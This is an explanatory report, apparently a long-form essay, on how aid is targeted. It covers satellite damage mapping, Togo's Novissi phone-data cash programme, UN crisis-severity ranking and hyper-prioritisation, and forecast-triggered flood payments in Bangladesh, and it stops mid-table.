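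Whether 75 percent accuracy is enough depends on what the map is for. Suppose SKAI correctly classifies 75 percent of damaged buildings and 75 percent of undamaged ones. In a town of 10,000 buildings, 500 of them damaged by a storm, it would correctly mark 375 as damaged but would also wrongly mark 2,375 undamaged ones. Only about one in seven marked buildings would be damaged. A charity that paid every marked household would spend most of its money on undamaged homes and miss 125 damaged ones.

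The same map could still help the charity choose between neighbourhoods. If 40 percent of the buildings are damaged in one neighbourhood and 5 percent in another, SKAI would mark 45 percent in the first and 27.5 percent in the second. The order is right, but the map shows less than twice as much damage in the first neighbourhood when there is really eight times as much. The ranking is reliable only if the errors are similar everywhere. If the model mistakes rusty metal roofs for damaged ones, it will exaggerate damage in neighbourhoods with many rusty roofs.

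### From damaged roofs to cash

GiveDirectly uses SKAI mainly to choose areas. After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022, SKAI compared aerial photographs from before and after the storm. GiveDirectly then used another tool, Delphi, to find groups of city blocks with both heavy damage and high poverty. The World Food Programme, the UN agency that helped develop SKAI, says that the tool scanned 410,000 buildings and that 4,761 low-income families received cash. The nine UNOSAT tests did not include this storm, so their accuracy figure may not apply to it.

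After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the charity's staff found and enrolled families in person and handed out debit cards, which took a few weeks. By the time of Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, they could do the work remotely in days, Fortune (2024) reported.

Adding poverty data, as Delphi does, matters because a damage map shows a wealthy owner's holiday home and a poor family's only home the same way. But an area's average can hide a poor household among richer neighbours, and the way the charity contacts people can exclude others. After Ian, GiveDirectly sent invitations through an app for managing food stamps, according to Communications of the ACM. This was a quick way to reach people whom the government had already judged to be poor, but a family that did not use the app would have received no invitation, even if SKAI had correctly marked its house as destroyed.

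### Needs that do not show

Satellite images can show damage to roofs and bridges, but not hunger, disease or lost wages. A house may look intact once floodwater has drained, even if the water ruined everything inside. A family can also be in danger in an undamaged house, for instance if the storm closed the only clinic that supplies its medicine.

Posts could in principle fill this gap, but the hurricane posts that Yao and colleagues collected in 2024 were also mostly about other things. On TikTok, 12,118 posts were about damaged infrastructure, 2,237 asked for essentials such as food and water, and 210 were about public health. The number of health posts may be low because few people fell ill, or because a collapsed bridge makes a more striking video than a medical problem such as a missed dose of insulin.

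Apparent needs also vary by social network. Posts about infrastructure outnumbered those about lost jobs, housing trouble and other economic disruption by five to one on TikTok, but the two were almost equal on Reddit. A charity might conclude that people mainly needed repairs if it monitored only TikTok, but might give cash if it monitored Reddit. To find poor people whose houses are intact, a charity needs other evidence, such as household surveys or the phone records that a cash programme in Togo used.

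## Togo's cash programme targeted with phone data

Covid-19 reached Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, in March 2020. Lockdowns forced many people to stop working, and on 8 April the government launched a cash programme called Novissi, which means "solidarity" in the Ewé language. The government had no register of poor households and had not collected data on wealth in its last census, in 2011.

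The government had a voter register, updated in late 2019, that listed where people lived and what work they did, so it offered cash to voters around the capital, Lomé, who had informal jobs such as hairdressing or driving a taxi. Applicants dialled a code on any mobile phone and received the money through the phone network. Women got $22.50 a month and men $20, for three months. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022), the main evaluation of the programme, reports that this phase paid roughly 510,000 people.

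In November 2020 the government and GiveDirectly extended Novissi to the countryside. They wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative districts, and had enough money for about 29 percent of the people there. The researchers who later evaluated the extension also designed its selection method. The programme used a model to select applicants based on how they had used their phones, so applicants didn't have to describe their hardship, post a photograph or have well-off friends.

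### From survey to payment

To find the poorest cantons, the researchers used existing estimates of wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square of the country. These came from another model, which had been trained to estimate wealth from satellite images using household surveys in neighbouring countries. The researchers averaged the squares in each canton, giving more weight to those where more people lived. These averages had a correlation of only 0.57 with consumption (the value of what people eat, use and buy) as measured by surveyors on the ground, so the list of 100 cantons was only approximately right.

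To choose people within the cantons, the researchers first needed to measure poverty in a sample of phone users, so surveyors interviewed 8,915 of them by phone in September 2020. Measuring a household's consumption properly means asking about more than 200 items, so the surveyors used a proxy means test, which estimates consumption from a few facts about a household's members and possessions. The researchers had used an in-person survey from 2018–19 to pick the 12 most informative facts.

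Togo's two phone companies then supplied records for March to September 2020. These showed whom each subscriber had called or texted, when, and through which mast, but not the content of calls or texts. They also covered mobile data and money transfers. Software reduced each subscriber's record to around 1,000 numbers, such as how many contacts the person had and how many masts their phone had used. The model learned from the survey sample which patterns were associated with low consumption, and then estimated every subscriber's daily consumption.

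The cut-off was $1.25 a day. Applicants below it who were registered to vote in an eligible canton got their first payment immediately, and the others got a text message turning them down. Women received $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months. By August 2021 the extension had paid 138,589 people (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*).

The Conversation's *How AI helped deliver cash aid to many of the poorest people* explains that the method relies on rich and poor people using their phones differently. But much of the model's predictive power came from where people made their calls. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test, compared with 0.35 for a version that used only the location of calls. Location predicted the test's results partly because the test itself took account of where a person lived.

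### How many of the poorest the model missed

A programme can make exclusion errors, by leaving out needy people, and inclusion errors, by paying people who should not receive aid. Suppose 1,000 households apply, each with one phone, and there is money for 290. A perfect method would pay the 290 poorest. In the rural extension, the phone model had an exclusion error of 53 percent, so it would reach 136 of those households and miss 154. It would still make 290 payments, so the other 154 would go to households that were not among the 290 poorest.

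The model would therefore classify 692 of the 1,000 households correctly. That sounds respectable, but drawing lots would get about 588 right.

The evaluation compared the phone model with other methods, both for the rural extension and for an imaginary nationwide programme. The results imply these numbers of missed households out of the 290 poorest:

| Method | Missed in the rural extension | Missed in a nationwide programme |
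|---|---|---|
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 226 (78%) | 220 (76%) |
| Drawing lots | 206 (71%) | 206 (71%) |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 194 (67%) | 151 (52%) |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 177 (61%) | 160 (55%) |
| Farm workers first | 171 (59%) | 139 (48%) |
| Phone model | 154 (53%) | 145 (50%) |
| Proxy means test for every household | not tested | 107 (37%) |

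The original rule for Lomé did worse than a lottery at selecting the poorest people. But the government had designed it for people who lost work in the lockdown, and they were often not the poorest.

The phone model's widely quoted 21 percent cut in exclusion errors, compared with choosing by place, comes from the rural extension, where the error rate was 53 percent with the phone model and 67 percent with targeting by canton. Targeting by prefecture worked better there than targeting by canton, and the phone model's reduction compared with it was 13 percent. Nationwide, the phone model barely beat targeting by canton and did slightly worse than simply paying farm workers, the poorest occupation.

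The last row shows what Togo could have done with a complete, up-to-date register of every household's members and possessions. Togo had no such register and could not build one during the pandemic. The 37 percent is also better than a real register would achieve, because real registers go out of date.

Another weakness of the rural figures is that the researchers had no consumption data from the phone survey, so they used the proxy means test to classify people as poor. That test explained only 48 percent of the variation in consumption nationwide, and a version made for rural households explained just 17 percent among them. Some of the phone model's apparent errors and successes may therefore be due to errors in the test. When the researchers used measured consumption and looked only at rural households, the phone model still clearly beat targeting by canton.

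Inclusion errors did less harm in Togo than they would in a richer country. About 76 percent of the people surveyed by phone were below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, so most of the 154 households paid by mistake were probably poor too.

### People the model never scored

The 53 percent includes only the model's mistakes about phone users. Many other people dropped out earlier. In the first two months, about 40 percent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72 percent of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If the poorest households in the example had registered at the same rate, only 84 of the 290 would have registered. The model was better at identifying poor people among those who registered, finding 61 percent of them, so the programme would have paid about 51 of the 84. The true figure is uncertain, and more people registered later, but poor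 publicity and an awkward form could exclude more people than the algorithm did.

The programme used phone records to select recipients, so people didn't need a moving story to get aid, but they still had to hear about the programme. It advertised on the radio and texted subscribers who seemed likely to qualify.

People without phones could not receive the payments. In rural Togo in 2018–19, 71 percent of men owned a phone but only 33 percent of women did. Households that gave the surveyors no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. The researchers found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they checked only households with phones. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that the model's accuracy also varied between regions.

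The designers reply that Novissi paid through the phone network to avoid spreading the virus, so people without access to a phone would have missed out however recipients were selected. That is a fair defence of the model, but the programme could have added another way to pay those people.

Several people could register on one handset, but each needed their own SIM card. If a family shared a card, the card's record mixed the habits of several people. People who registered with a new or spare card had no record. About 27 percent of the cards used to register in the first two months had not been used to call or text in the months that the model examined, so it could not score them.

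### Lasting poverty and sudden hunger

A pandemic can leave a tailor in Lomé hungry within weeks, while phone records from before it still suggest a steady income. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) tested how well phone records predict different kinds of hardship in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation with household possessions, a sign of long-term wealth, ranged from 0.20 in Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo. For food security (whether people have enough to eat), it ranged from 0.04 to 0.17.

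A randomised trial of Novissi found the same weakness. Of the 49,083 people who qualified in the first three months, 27,673 got their payments straight away and the rest waited until June 2021. A survey in May found that those already paid had slightly better food security (by 0.06 standard deviations) and mental health (0.07). The researchers then tried to detect these gains from phone records, but their models explained less than 5 percent of the variation in food security and did not detect the improvement.

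Novissi's extension therefore directed money to people who had probably been poor for a long time. Many of them were surely in need during the pandemic, but the model could not identify which of them were going hungry. The designers say the government's goal was to find the poorest. They suggest that after a disaster, a model could instead use sudden changes in phone use to identify people whose consumption has collapsed. That may be hard, since adding changes in phone use did not help the models predict food security in the trial, though the gains to be detected were small and nearly everyone in the sample was poor.

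Models also go out of date as people's circumstances and phone habits change. When the researchers used a model and phone records that were about 18 months old, the share of the poorest they identified dropped by 5 to 7 percentage points. In the example, another 15 to 20 households would miss out, removing most of the advantage over choosing by prefecture. Togo avoided this by finishing its survey just before the extension began, but a government that reuses an old model to save time may gain little from it.

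### Privacy and gaming

The researchers asked the people they surveyed for permission to examine their phone records. But the data covered 5.8 million subscribers, and the model estimated the consumption of people who had never applied. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and kept the data on secure servers, but acknowledged that some people in such data can often still be identified. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) cites studies that inferred people's religion, politics and sexual orientation from phone records. A government could also reuse the data to track opponents or migrants.

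Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, interviewed 124 people in rural Togo and asked 32 of them specifically about privacy. These villagers worried mainly about shame, jealousy and their own autonomy, whereas experts tend to fear surveillance by governments and companies. In early interviews, some people wrongly believed that the phone records included what they had said on calls, so consent means little unless somebody first explains what the data contain.

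Differential privacy, the technique in the 2024 paper, reduces the risk by adding random noise to data so that the results reveal little about any one person. However, the noise can push somebody near the cut-off onto the wrong side of it. In a later project in Bangladesh, the researchers gave the phone companies a program that calculated the summary numbers only for households that had agreed. The researchers never saw the raw records.

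People might also change their behaviour to qualify. This would have been hard in the first round because the phone records ended before the extension began. In a permanent programme, applicants might make fewer calls or keep a rarely used second SIM card. A simple rule, such as paying those who spend least on calls, would be especially easy to exploit, and in Togo it would also have missed 68 percent of the poorest. The designers argue that a model with a thousand inputs is harder to game, but its decisions are also harder to explain to rejected applicants.

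Uncertainty about the rules can also do harm. In Indonesia, officials ranked households partly by their jobs. *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) reports that formal employment fell by around 8 percent in the first year after the later rounds of payments, mainly because recipients were less likely to move into formal jobs. They may have feared losing future aid if the government could see their wages. It is unknown whether an opaque model would make people more or less cautious.

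### A comparison in Bangladesh

The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo has also targeted aid using phone records, and Nigeria's has used satellite maps of poverty. The most thorough test since Togo took place in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three targeting methods using measured consumption for 5,006 households.

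The programme aimed to reach the poorest 21 percent, or 210 of every 1,000 households. The proxy means test would find 109 of them, the phone model 67, meetings where neighbours ranked one another 55, and a lottery 44. The phone model did worse than in Togo, probably because these households all lived in one fairly uniform area and the evaluation included households without phones. Adding phone records to the proxy means test did not improve it, but *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in Afghanistan that did find a benefit from combining phone and survey data.

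The neighbours were more likely than either model to choose widows and widowers. The neighbours may have known about hardship that the survey missed, or felt that widowed people deserved help regardless of how much they consumed. People who had seen both methods were 35 percentage points more likely to call the neighbours' choice fair than the phone model's. But the researchers had told them almost nothing about how the phone model worked, so the gap may partly reflect how little they understood it.

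A proxy means test is more accurate than the phone model but costs more, because surveyors have to visit every household. In Bangladesh, screening about 100,000 households would have cost $177,900 with a proxy means test and $46,600 with the phone model. On a budget of $5 million, the extra cost would have reduced each payment only from $236 to $229. Counting a dollar as worth more to a poorer household, the researchers calculated that the proxy means test would achieve 58.5 percent of the benefit of perfect selection, and the phone model 45.1 percent.

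In Togo, the phone model did slightly better, at 68.1 percent to 65.7 percent. Its true advantage may be larger, because the paper may have understated the cost of a survey. It gives a cost of $4 per household in Togo, but its total of $311,650 for 207,000 households fits the Bangladeshi price of $1.25. However, the comparison left out households without phones, which favours the phone model.

The choice between phone data and surveys depends mainly on the budget per household screened. If a survey costs $4 per household, the phone model was better for budgets below $15 in Bangladesh and below $51 in Togo. Of 95 countries, 66 spent more than $51 per household on cash aid, so a survey would suit them better. The designers recommend phone data as a supplement for emergencies and places with poor records, not as a replacement for surveys.

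### Togo after the pandemic

Novissi led to a permanent government unit, the Togo AI Lab, where around 20 specialists analyse satellite and official data. According to the Fund for Innovation in Development's *Inside the Togo AI Lab* (2026), the lab works on questions such as where to build a hospital and how to forecast harvests.

The programme still has critics at home. *Togo / Le programme Novissi vanté en Corée du Sud* (NK, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, called it a scandal after the digital minister presented it at a summit in Seoul in October 2026. The article cites a state audit court report that found irregularities in the ministry's handling of Covid funds in 2020, including spending without a legal basis. These complaints are about the accounts, not how the model chose recipients.

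Togo now has a larger programme for its poorest households, called ASTRE. Its 2027 budget is 31.56 billion CFA francs (about $57 million at the exchange rate of the Novissi payments), nearly nine times that of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Togo* (2026). If ASTRE spent all of it on cash and screened every household in the country (about 1.6 million, assuming five people in each), it would have roughly $35 per household. By the researchers' estimates for Togo, a survey would then be the better choice if it cost $1.25 per household, and the phone model would be better if the survey cost $4.

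## How the United Nations ranks crises by severity

The UN uses the Joint and Intersectoral Analysis Framework (JIAF) to compare districts in dozens of countries. Many of them have nothing like the existing records from two phone companies that Togo's programme used to compare people in one country. The JIAF combines surveys, clinic records and the judgment of aid workers to give each district a severity score from 1 to 5 and a count of people in need. Photographs and personal stories play no part in the calculation, but it can only be done where someone has collected the data.

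The *JIAF 2.0 Technical Manual* (2023) sets out the rules. It comes from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum where UN agencies and other large aid organisations agree on common standards.

### Scoring one district

Aid agencies divide their work into sectors, such as food, health and shelter. Specialists in each sector estimate how many people in a district need help. They also score the district from 1, where people can meet their basic needs, to 5, where services have collapsed or people cannot meet those needs at all. Take an invented district of 200,000 people:

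| Sector | People in need | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 90,000 | 4 |
| Water and sanitation | 80,000 | 4 |
| Health | 70,000 | 4 |
| Protection from violence and abuse | 60,000 | 3 |
| Shelter | 50,000 | 3 |
| Education | 40,000 | 3 |
| Nutrition | 20,000 | 4 |
| Camp management | 10,000 | 2 |

The district's draft score is 4 if at least four sectors are in Phase 4 or worse, and scores of 2 and 3 work the same way. A score of 5 requires at least two sectors in Phase 5 and two more in Phase 4 or worse. This district has exactly four sectors in Phase 4, so its draft score is 4.

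Analysts then check the draft against evidence of what is happening to people. Two of the main indicators are the death rate and acute malnutrition among children under five, measured by their weight for their height:

| Phase | Deaths per 10,000 people per day | Children with acute malnutrition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | under 0.5 | under 5% |
| 2. Stressed | under 0.5 | 5–9.9% |
| 3. Severe | 0.5–0.99 | 10–14.9% |
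| 4. Extreme | 1–1.99 | 15–29.9% |
| 5. Catastrophic | 2 or more | 30% or more |

The others are epidemics, human rights violations and the desperate measures that households take to get by.

Suppose 24 people die in the district each day, or 1.2 per 10,000, and 17 percent of young children are acutely malnourished. Both figures fall in Phase 4, so the district keeps its draft score if the other indicators agree. If one indicator is two phases away from the draft score, or at least two are one phase away, the software flags the district and analysts from all the sectors discuss it at a workshop. The Global Protection Cluster (2023), a network of agencies that work to protect civilians, explained when the method was new that the analysts have to reach agreement because no formula sets the final score.

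The workshop matters because the counting rule can badly understate a crisis. Suppose food, nutrition and health are all in Phase 5 in another district, but every other sector is in Phase 3. The draft score is only 3, because just three sectors are in Phase 4 or worse, even though people may be starving. The software flags any district with a sector in Phase 5 so that the analysts can consider raising its score.

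To count the people in need, analysts normally take the largest sector figure, which here is the 90,000 people who need food. Adding up the sectors would give 420,000, more than twice the population, because the same person may need food, water and a doctor. But 90,000 is the lowest total that fits the sector figures, and it is right only if everyone who needs any kind of help also needs food. If 30,000 of the people without clean water have enough to eat, at least 120,000 people need help.

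The total also depends on where planners draw boundaries. If 50,000 people in one district need only food and 50,000 in the next need only water, the method counts 100,000 people in need when planners treat the districts separately, but 50,000 when they treat them as one.

The severity score describes a district as a whole. When IASC published the manual, it had not yet found a way to divide residents among the phases. If planners use the scores to set priorities, a starving family in a Phase 3 district may rank below a family with milder problems in a Phase 4 district. IASC advised that the results "should not be used to prioritize one crisis over another" and that all needs were urgent. Two years later, a shortage of money led the UN to use the phases to decide whom to help first.

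### The hunger scale and its critics

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), run jointly by UN agencies, charities and governments, is an older scale that covers only hunger. It also has five phases, from minimal hunger through "crisis" (Phase 3) and "emergency" (Phase 4) to catastrophe or famine. Unlike the JIAF, it estimates how many people are in each phase. An area as a whole gets the worst phase that at least a fifth of its people have reached.

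FAO's *Countries requiring external assistance for food* (2026), a list from the UN's food and agriculture agency, includes a projection that 2.1 million people in Kenya's dry lands, or 12 percent of the population there, would be in Phase 3 or worse between November 2026 and January 2027. That share is below the one-fifth threshold for the region as a whole, so a map with a single colour for the region would not show these people. The IPC avoids much of this problem by classifying smaller areas. The World Food Programme's annual report, WFP (2026), put about 1.4 million people in six countries and territories in Phase 5, the top of the scale, in 2025.

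An area is in famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of young children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day. Governments have reason to dispute a finding of famine, since it may suggest they caused it or failed to stop it. Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, shortly before the IPC's experts reported famine in five areas of the country.

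In August 2025 the IPC found famine in Gaza City and the surrounding area. Israel's government rejected the finding and accused the IPC of halving the malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 percent. But the 30 percent threshold applies when malnutrition is measured by children's weight for their height, and the 15 percent threshold when it is measured by the circumference of their upper arms, which health workers can check quickly with a tape. Both thresholds predate the war, since the JIAF manual listed them for its own Phase 5 in July 2023.

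Israel's objection about deaths was harder to answer. Recorded deaths from hunger were below the famine threshold, but the IPC's experts inferred that many more had gone unrecorded. Their inference is plausible because the territory's health system has largely broken down, but it means the finding depends partly on expert judgment.

### The shorter list

American funding for the UN's appeals fell from $11 billion in 2024 to $2.5 billion in 2025, according to OCHA's *Under fire and under pressure*. At the start of 2025, humanitarian planners aimed to help 189.5 million people. By June, the full plan covered 178.7 million people and required $44 billion. In a step it called hyper-prioritisation, OCHA then published a shorter plan, requiring $29.1 billion, that listed 114.4 million people to reach first.

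Tom Fletcher, the UN's relief chief, defended the shorter plan in the foreword to OCHA's *A hyper-prioritized Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025). He argued that funding cuts had left agencies no other option and that they had to save as many lives as they could with the money they had. He called the shorter plan "the tip of the iceberg" and wrote, "Our appeal for less money does not mean that there are less needs." He said that donors should still fund the full plan.

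The figures support him on the lack of money. By 10 June donors had provided $5.5 billion, about an eighth of the full request, so agencies were going to leave most people out whatever they published. A public rule at least gave them a reason to start with the worst-hit districts rather than the easiest ones. But putting the most severe cases first does not necessarily save the most lives, because the cost of reaching people varies widely. Lilly argued in a July 2026 interview, *Damian Lilly on Cost Efficiency*, that cost efficiency should be more central to rebuilding the aid system.

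Country teams began with districts in Phases 4 and 5 and with activities that save lives, though they could add others. The plans for refugees and migrants instead ranked aid by type, with food, water, shelter and emergency health care first, education and help with earning a living second, and long-term integration last. According to OCHA, planners kept 27.8 million of the 35 million people in these plans, or 79 percent. If the two kinds of plan don't overlap, the country plans kept about 87 million of 144 million people, or 60 percent.

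A refugee was therefore more likely to stay on the list than someone who had fled within their own country. Refugees may have been worse off on average, but the two rules cannot show this. The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) has proposed using one severity framework for both groups.

The UN kept the approach for 2026. It counted 239 million people in need, aimed to reach 135 million and gave priority to 87 million of them. According to OCHA's *Somalia Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan* (2026), 4.8 million people in Somalia needed help, the target was 2.4 million, and 1.6 million had priority. The number in need had fallen by 20 percent in a year, but the target by 47 percent.

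Heilprin reported that by mid-October agencies had reached more than 40 million of the 87 million. In December the UN said aid had reached 95 million people during the year, according to Global Issues. If the 31 million people with severe needs who received no aid were all on the priority list, agencies reached about 56 million people on the list and 39 million who were not on it. Some of those 39 million may have lived where roads were open, or where donors had tied their money to particular projects.

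A person who was "reached" may not have received enough aid. The Lowy Institute's *The aid system is doing less with less* reports that for eight months agencies met none of the minimum humanitarian standards for 600,000 displaced people in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### Objections from Lilly and Pearson

In October 2026 Lilly and Pearson argued that hyper-prioritisation had serious side effects. They noted that the UN's count of people in need had fallen from 339 million in 2023 to 239 million in 2026, while displacement and hunger had grown. They attributed the drop partly to new methods and partly to what they considered an arbitrary redefinition of need, made under political pressure to keep the numbers down. Planners had narrowed the areas they examined and focused on needs caused by shocks, such as a war or a flood, rather than by long-term problems.

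OCHA also denies that the lower count means less suffering. It attributed the decrease to "more focused analysis", although ALNAP's *Humanitarian Year in Review* (2025) found the basis for it unclear. According to OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026*, the number of people in need in Burkina Faso fell by 25 percent to 4.4 million, mainly because planners now included only areas in Phase 3 or worse. A poor family in a Phase 2 district could have dropped out of the count without its circumstances changing.

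A narrower definition can reasonably be defended, because emergency aid had expanded into work that looks more like long-term development, and a chronic shortage of schools needs a different response from a siege. But the totals from before and after the change are not comparable, so the fall from 339 million to 239 million is weak evidence that fewer people are suffering.

The full target fell from 75 percent of people in need in 2015 to 56 percent in 2026. Another of Lilly and Pearson's figures, 38 percent for 2026, overstates this fall. It matches the share of people in need on the priority list in 2025. The 2026 priority list covered 36 percent.

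Planners who base targets on expected funding believe that a modest request is more likely to succeed. Lilly and Pearson's research on response plans, including those for Chad and Somalia, found that changing the request from year to year made little difference to what donors gave. If that is right, asking for less doesn't raise more money, and it leaves planners without an accurate record of need.

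It would also mean that asking for more money doesn't bring in more. Fletcher would still have to decide whom to help first, even if he published every need in full. The two sides disagree more about whether the available money should affect the UN's count of people in need than about triage. Lilly and Pearson want the UN to measure need consistently and to set targets without guessing what donors want to hear.

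Some charities and donors already distrust the numbers. ICVA's *Collective Humanitarian Planning* (2025), a position paper from a network of aid organisations, says that inconsistent and opaque use of the JIAF makes the results hard to rely on. It also says that planning is driven by what agencies exist to supply, and that the people who need help have too little influence over it.

### Money for what donors overlook

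Donors are free to ignore a severity ranking. The UN can partly make up for this through its Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), a common pool that governments and private donors pay into. OCHA manages the fund and reserves some of the money for crises that donors have neglected.

Global Issues' *‘Money alone won’t get us there’* (2026) reports that OCHA released $160 million for 12 underfunded crises on 2 October 2026. Afghanistan, Yemen and the Palestinian territories got $18 million each, Sudan and Somalia $16 million each, and South Sudan $15 million. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger got $10 million each, Chad $9 million, Cameroon $6 million and Cuba $4 million. The remaining $10 million was for people with disabilities in the same 12 places. OCHA bases such decisions on more than 100 indicators and consultation with its partners.

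The fund gives money to crises that are short of it, even those that get a lot of attention. Gaza has had far more news coverage than most crises, but the Palestinian territories received one of the largest grants. Cuba, which needed much less, also received one. A ranking by severity alone might have left it out.

CERF money can keep a clinic open for some months, but the amounts are too small to replace a large donor. The $160 million is about half a percent of what the UN requested for 2026, and Sudan's grant comes to about 53 cents for each of the 30.4 million people there who needed aid in 2025. The release brought CERF's spending for the year to $483 million, less than half of the $1 billion it aims to raise annually.

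Some of these crises need better access for aid workers as well as more money. Fletcher has asked governments to help aid workers get into ten places, five of which are among the 12 crises. Better access in those ten places would let aid reach 11 million more people.

### When the surveys stop

If the agency responsible for health in the invented Phase 4 district lost its funding and stopped its surveys, only three sectors would still have evidence of Phase 4 conditions, so the draft score would fall to 3. The district would then no longer be among those planners consider first, even though its residents' health had not improved.

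The JIAF has some protection against this. The software flags a district when a sector gives no figure for people in need, and analysts can use indirect evidence, such as a sudden rise in visits to nutrition clinics. The death rate might also show that the score is too low. But death rates often come from surveys, and data on clinic visits stops when a clinic closes.

Aid cuts have made gaps in the data more likely. The UN's migration agency runs the Displacement Tracking Matrix, which counts people who have fled their homes. Planners have used its data in up to 95 percent of recent country plans. ALNAP reported in December 2025 that three-quarters of the system's 80 operations might close in 2026 without new funding. At the start of 2025, the American government cut off funding for FEWS NET, a famine warning network that relied on that money.

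Agencies have also closed offices whose staff would have noticed conditions getting worse. The UN refugee agency reduced its presence in around 185 places. OCHA reportedly cut its local offices in Colombia from 16 to four, not counting the one in the capital. In March 2025, UN and other aid leaders selected eight countries, including Colombia, Nigeria and Pakistan, for a faster exit from the international system for coordinating emergency aid. Lilly and Pearson fear that nobody will report the remaining needs in places like these.

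ALNAP describes how the problem can reinforce itself. Agencies keep staff in the districts that the plans put first, and planners favour districts where agencies can work. If conditions worsen somewhere else, people there are less likely to be counted or helped. Limited evidence also makes it easier for a government to deny that it has a crisis. However, ALNAP's evidence mostly concerns lost staff and threatened surveys, and it does not identify a crisis that the UN ranked too low as a result. Such a case would be hard to find because the data needed to identify it are missing.

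One remedy is to publish the quality of the evidence beside the score. ACAPS, a group that analyses humanitarian needs, does this in the INFORM Severity Index, a separate scale that rates whole crises and gives a reliability level for each. Donors can then tell a mild crisis from a poorly measured one, and could pay for a survey before deciding that a low score means low need.

### Where AI enters

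In its 2023 manual, the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) said that no adequate or reliable model could analyse the severity of crises using algorithms and statistics alone. AI has improved greatly since then, but even a better model cannot determine how many children are malnourished in a district where nobody has measured them.

Aid agencies use much of their AI for work other than ranking crises. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), which helps people uprooted by war and disaster, says it is using AI in 20 projects to reach more people faster. One of its better-known tools, Signpost, is a group of apps and social media channels that answers questions in several languages from people in dangerous situations. Signpost had reached 18 million people by November 2024, according to Beaty (2024), and the IRC expected AI to increase that reach tenfold and cut response times by 99 percent.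 Another of the better-known tools, aprendIA, gives lessons to children and teachers over services such as WhatsApp.

These tools can do harm, for example by sending a family to a shelter that has closed, but they don't decide which family the IRC should help first. The IRC says it builds its own AI agents for specific jobs instead of relying on general chatbots, limits what each agent may do, and monitors every one in use.

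A tool that summarises evidence can affect the ranking more directly, even if it does no ranking itself. ALNAP reports that aid agencies in Colombia are making more use of AI to synthesise information for their planning. If agencies summarise hundreds of community meetings this way and the model leaves out a problem that only a few people raised, such as a lack of insulin, the analysts at the workshop may never hear of it. The district's score would then not reflect the problem.

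Models that estimate need affect the ranking more directly. The World Food Programme's online hunger map has used machine learning to estimate how many people lack enough food in places without recent surveys. This could keep a crisis from looking mild just because no one has surveyed the district, but the model must be trained on surveys from elsewhere. Togo's phone model lost accuracy as its data aged, and phone records predicted hunger poorly. Cutting surveys because a model can fill the gaps would gradually remove the data needed to train and check it.

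Agencies could test such a model before relying on it. They could choose districts with good surveys, withhold those surveys from the model, use it to estimate hunger there, and count how often its estimates would have moved a Phase 4 district off the priority list. The test should include remote and dangerous districts, because a model that works well near a capital may fail where surveys are most likely to stop.

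## Aid released by flood forecasts

A UN severity score rises only after people have gone hungry or fallen ill and somebody has recorded it. Forecasters can often predict a flood on a large river several days ahead, which gives aid agencies time to send money before the worst of the harm. In an approach called anticipatory action, agencies agree in advance on a plan, its funding and the forecast threshold at which they will release the money.

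Warnings alone may achieve little. Forecasters gave increasingly dire warnings about Somalia for 11 months before the UN declared a famine there in July 2011, but most international help came after the declaration, as Labeille and Kirby recount in *The Price of Preparedness* (2026). Nearly 260,000 people died, half of them children under five. When a forecast passing a set threshold releases aid, nobody has to persuade donors once the warning arrives. Because the money moves before there are any pictures of victims, competing television news can't delay it. Emotional salience could still influence which countries get a plan.

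### The Jamuna flood of 2020

The UN tried this on a large scale along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the plan for the pilot, distinguishes people "at risk", whom the pilot aimed to help, from people already "in need", who normally receive relief. The UN's relief chief approved the plan on 26 June 2020, and the UN fund that also supports neglected crises set aside $5.34 million for it.

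The plan had two thresholds, both based on forecasts for a single gauging station. Preparations would start if a ten-day forecast showed a more than 50 percent chance that the flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days. A flood of that size occurs about once every five years. Payments would start if a five-day forecast showed the water reaching 0.85 metres above the official danger level.

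The river forecast crossed the first threshold on 4 July, and the World Food Programme (WFP) began phoning poor families on existing lists to check their details. It crossed the second on 11 July, and over half the payments went out three days later. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026), the main study of the pilot, reports that 23,434 households got 4,500 taka each, about $53 or two weeks' food. On average, the money arrived seven days before the local flood peak. In the 2019 floods, cash from the same UN fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

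Acting quickly meant the programme reached fewer households than planned. WFP was supposed to pay 55,500 households and managed to contact 38,000. It could pay only people with a working bKash account, because bKash was the only one of the country's 16 mobile payment companies it had hired. Families whose accounts were dormant or with another company got nothing, even if their homes were highly exposed to flooding.

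### What the early cash changed

Those exclusions gave Pople and colleagues a comparison group. They surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded, all from the same lists and areas. Most of the interviews took place 10 to 12 weeks after the payments. After adjusting for differences between the households, they found:

| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
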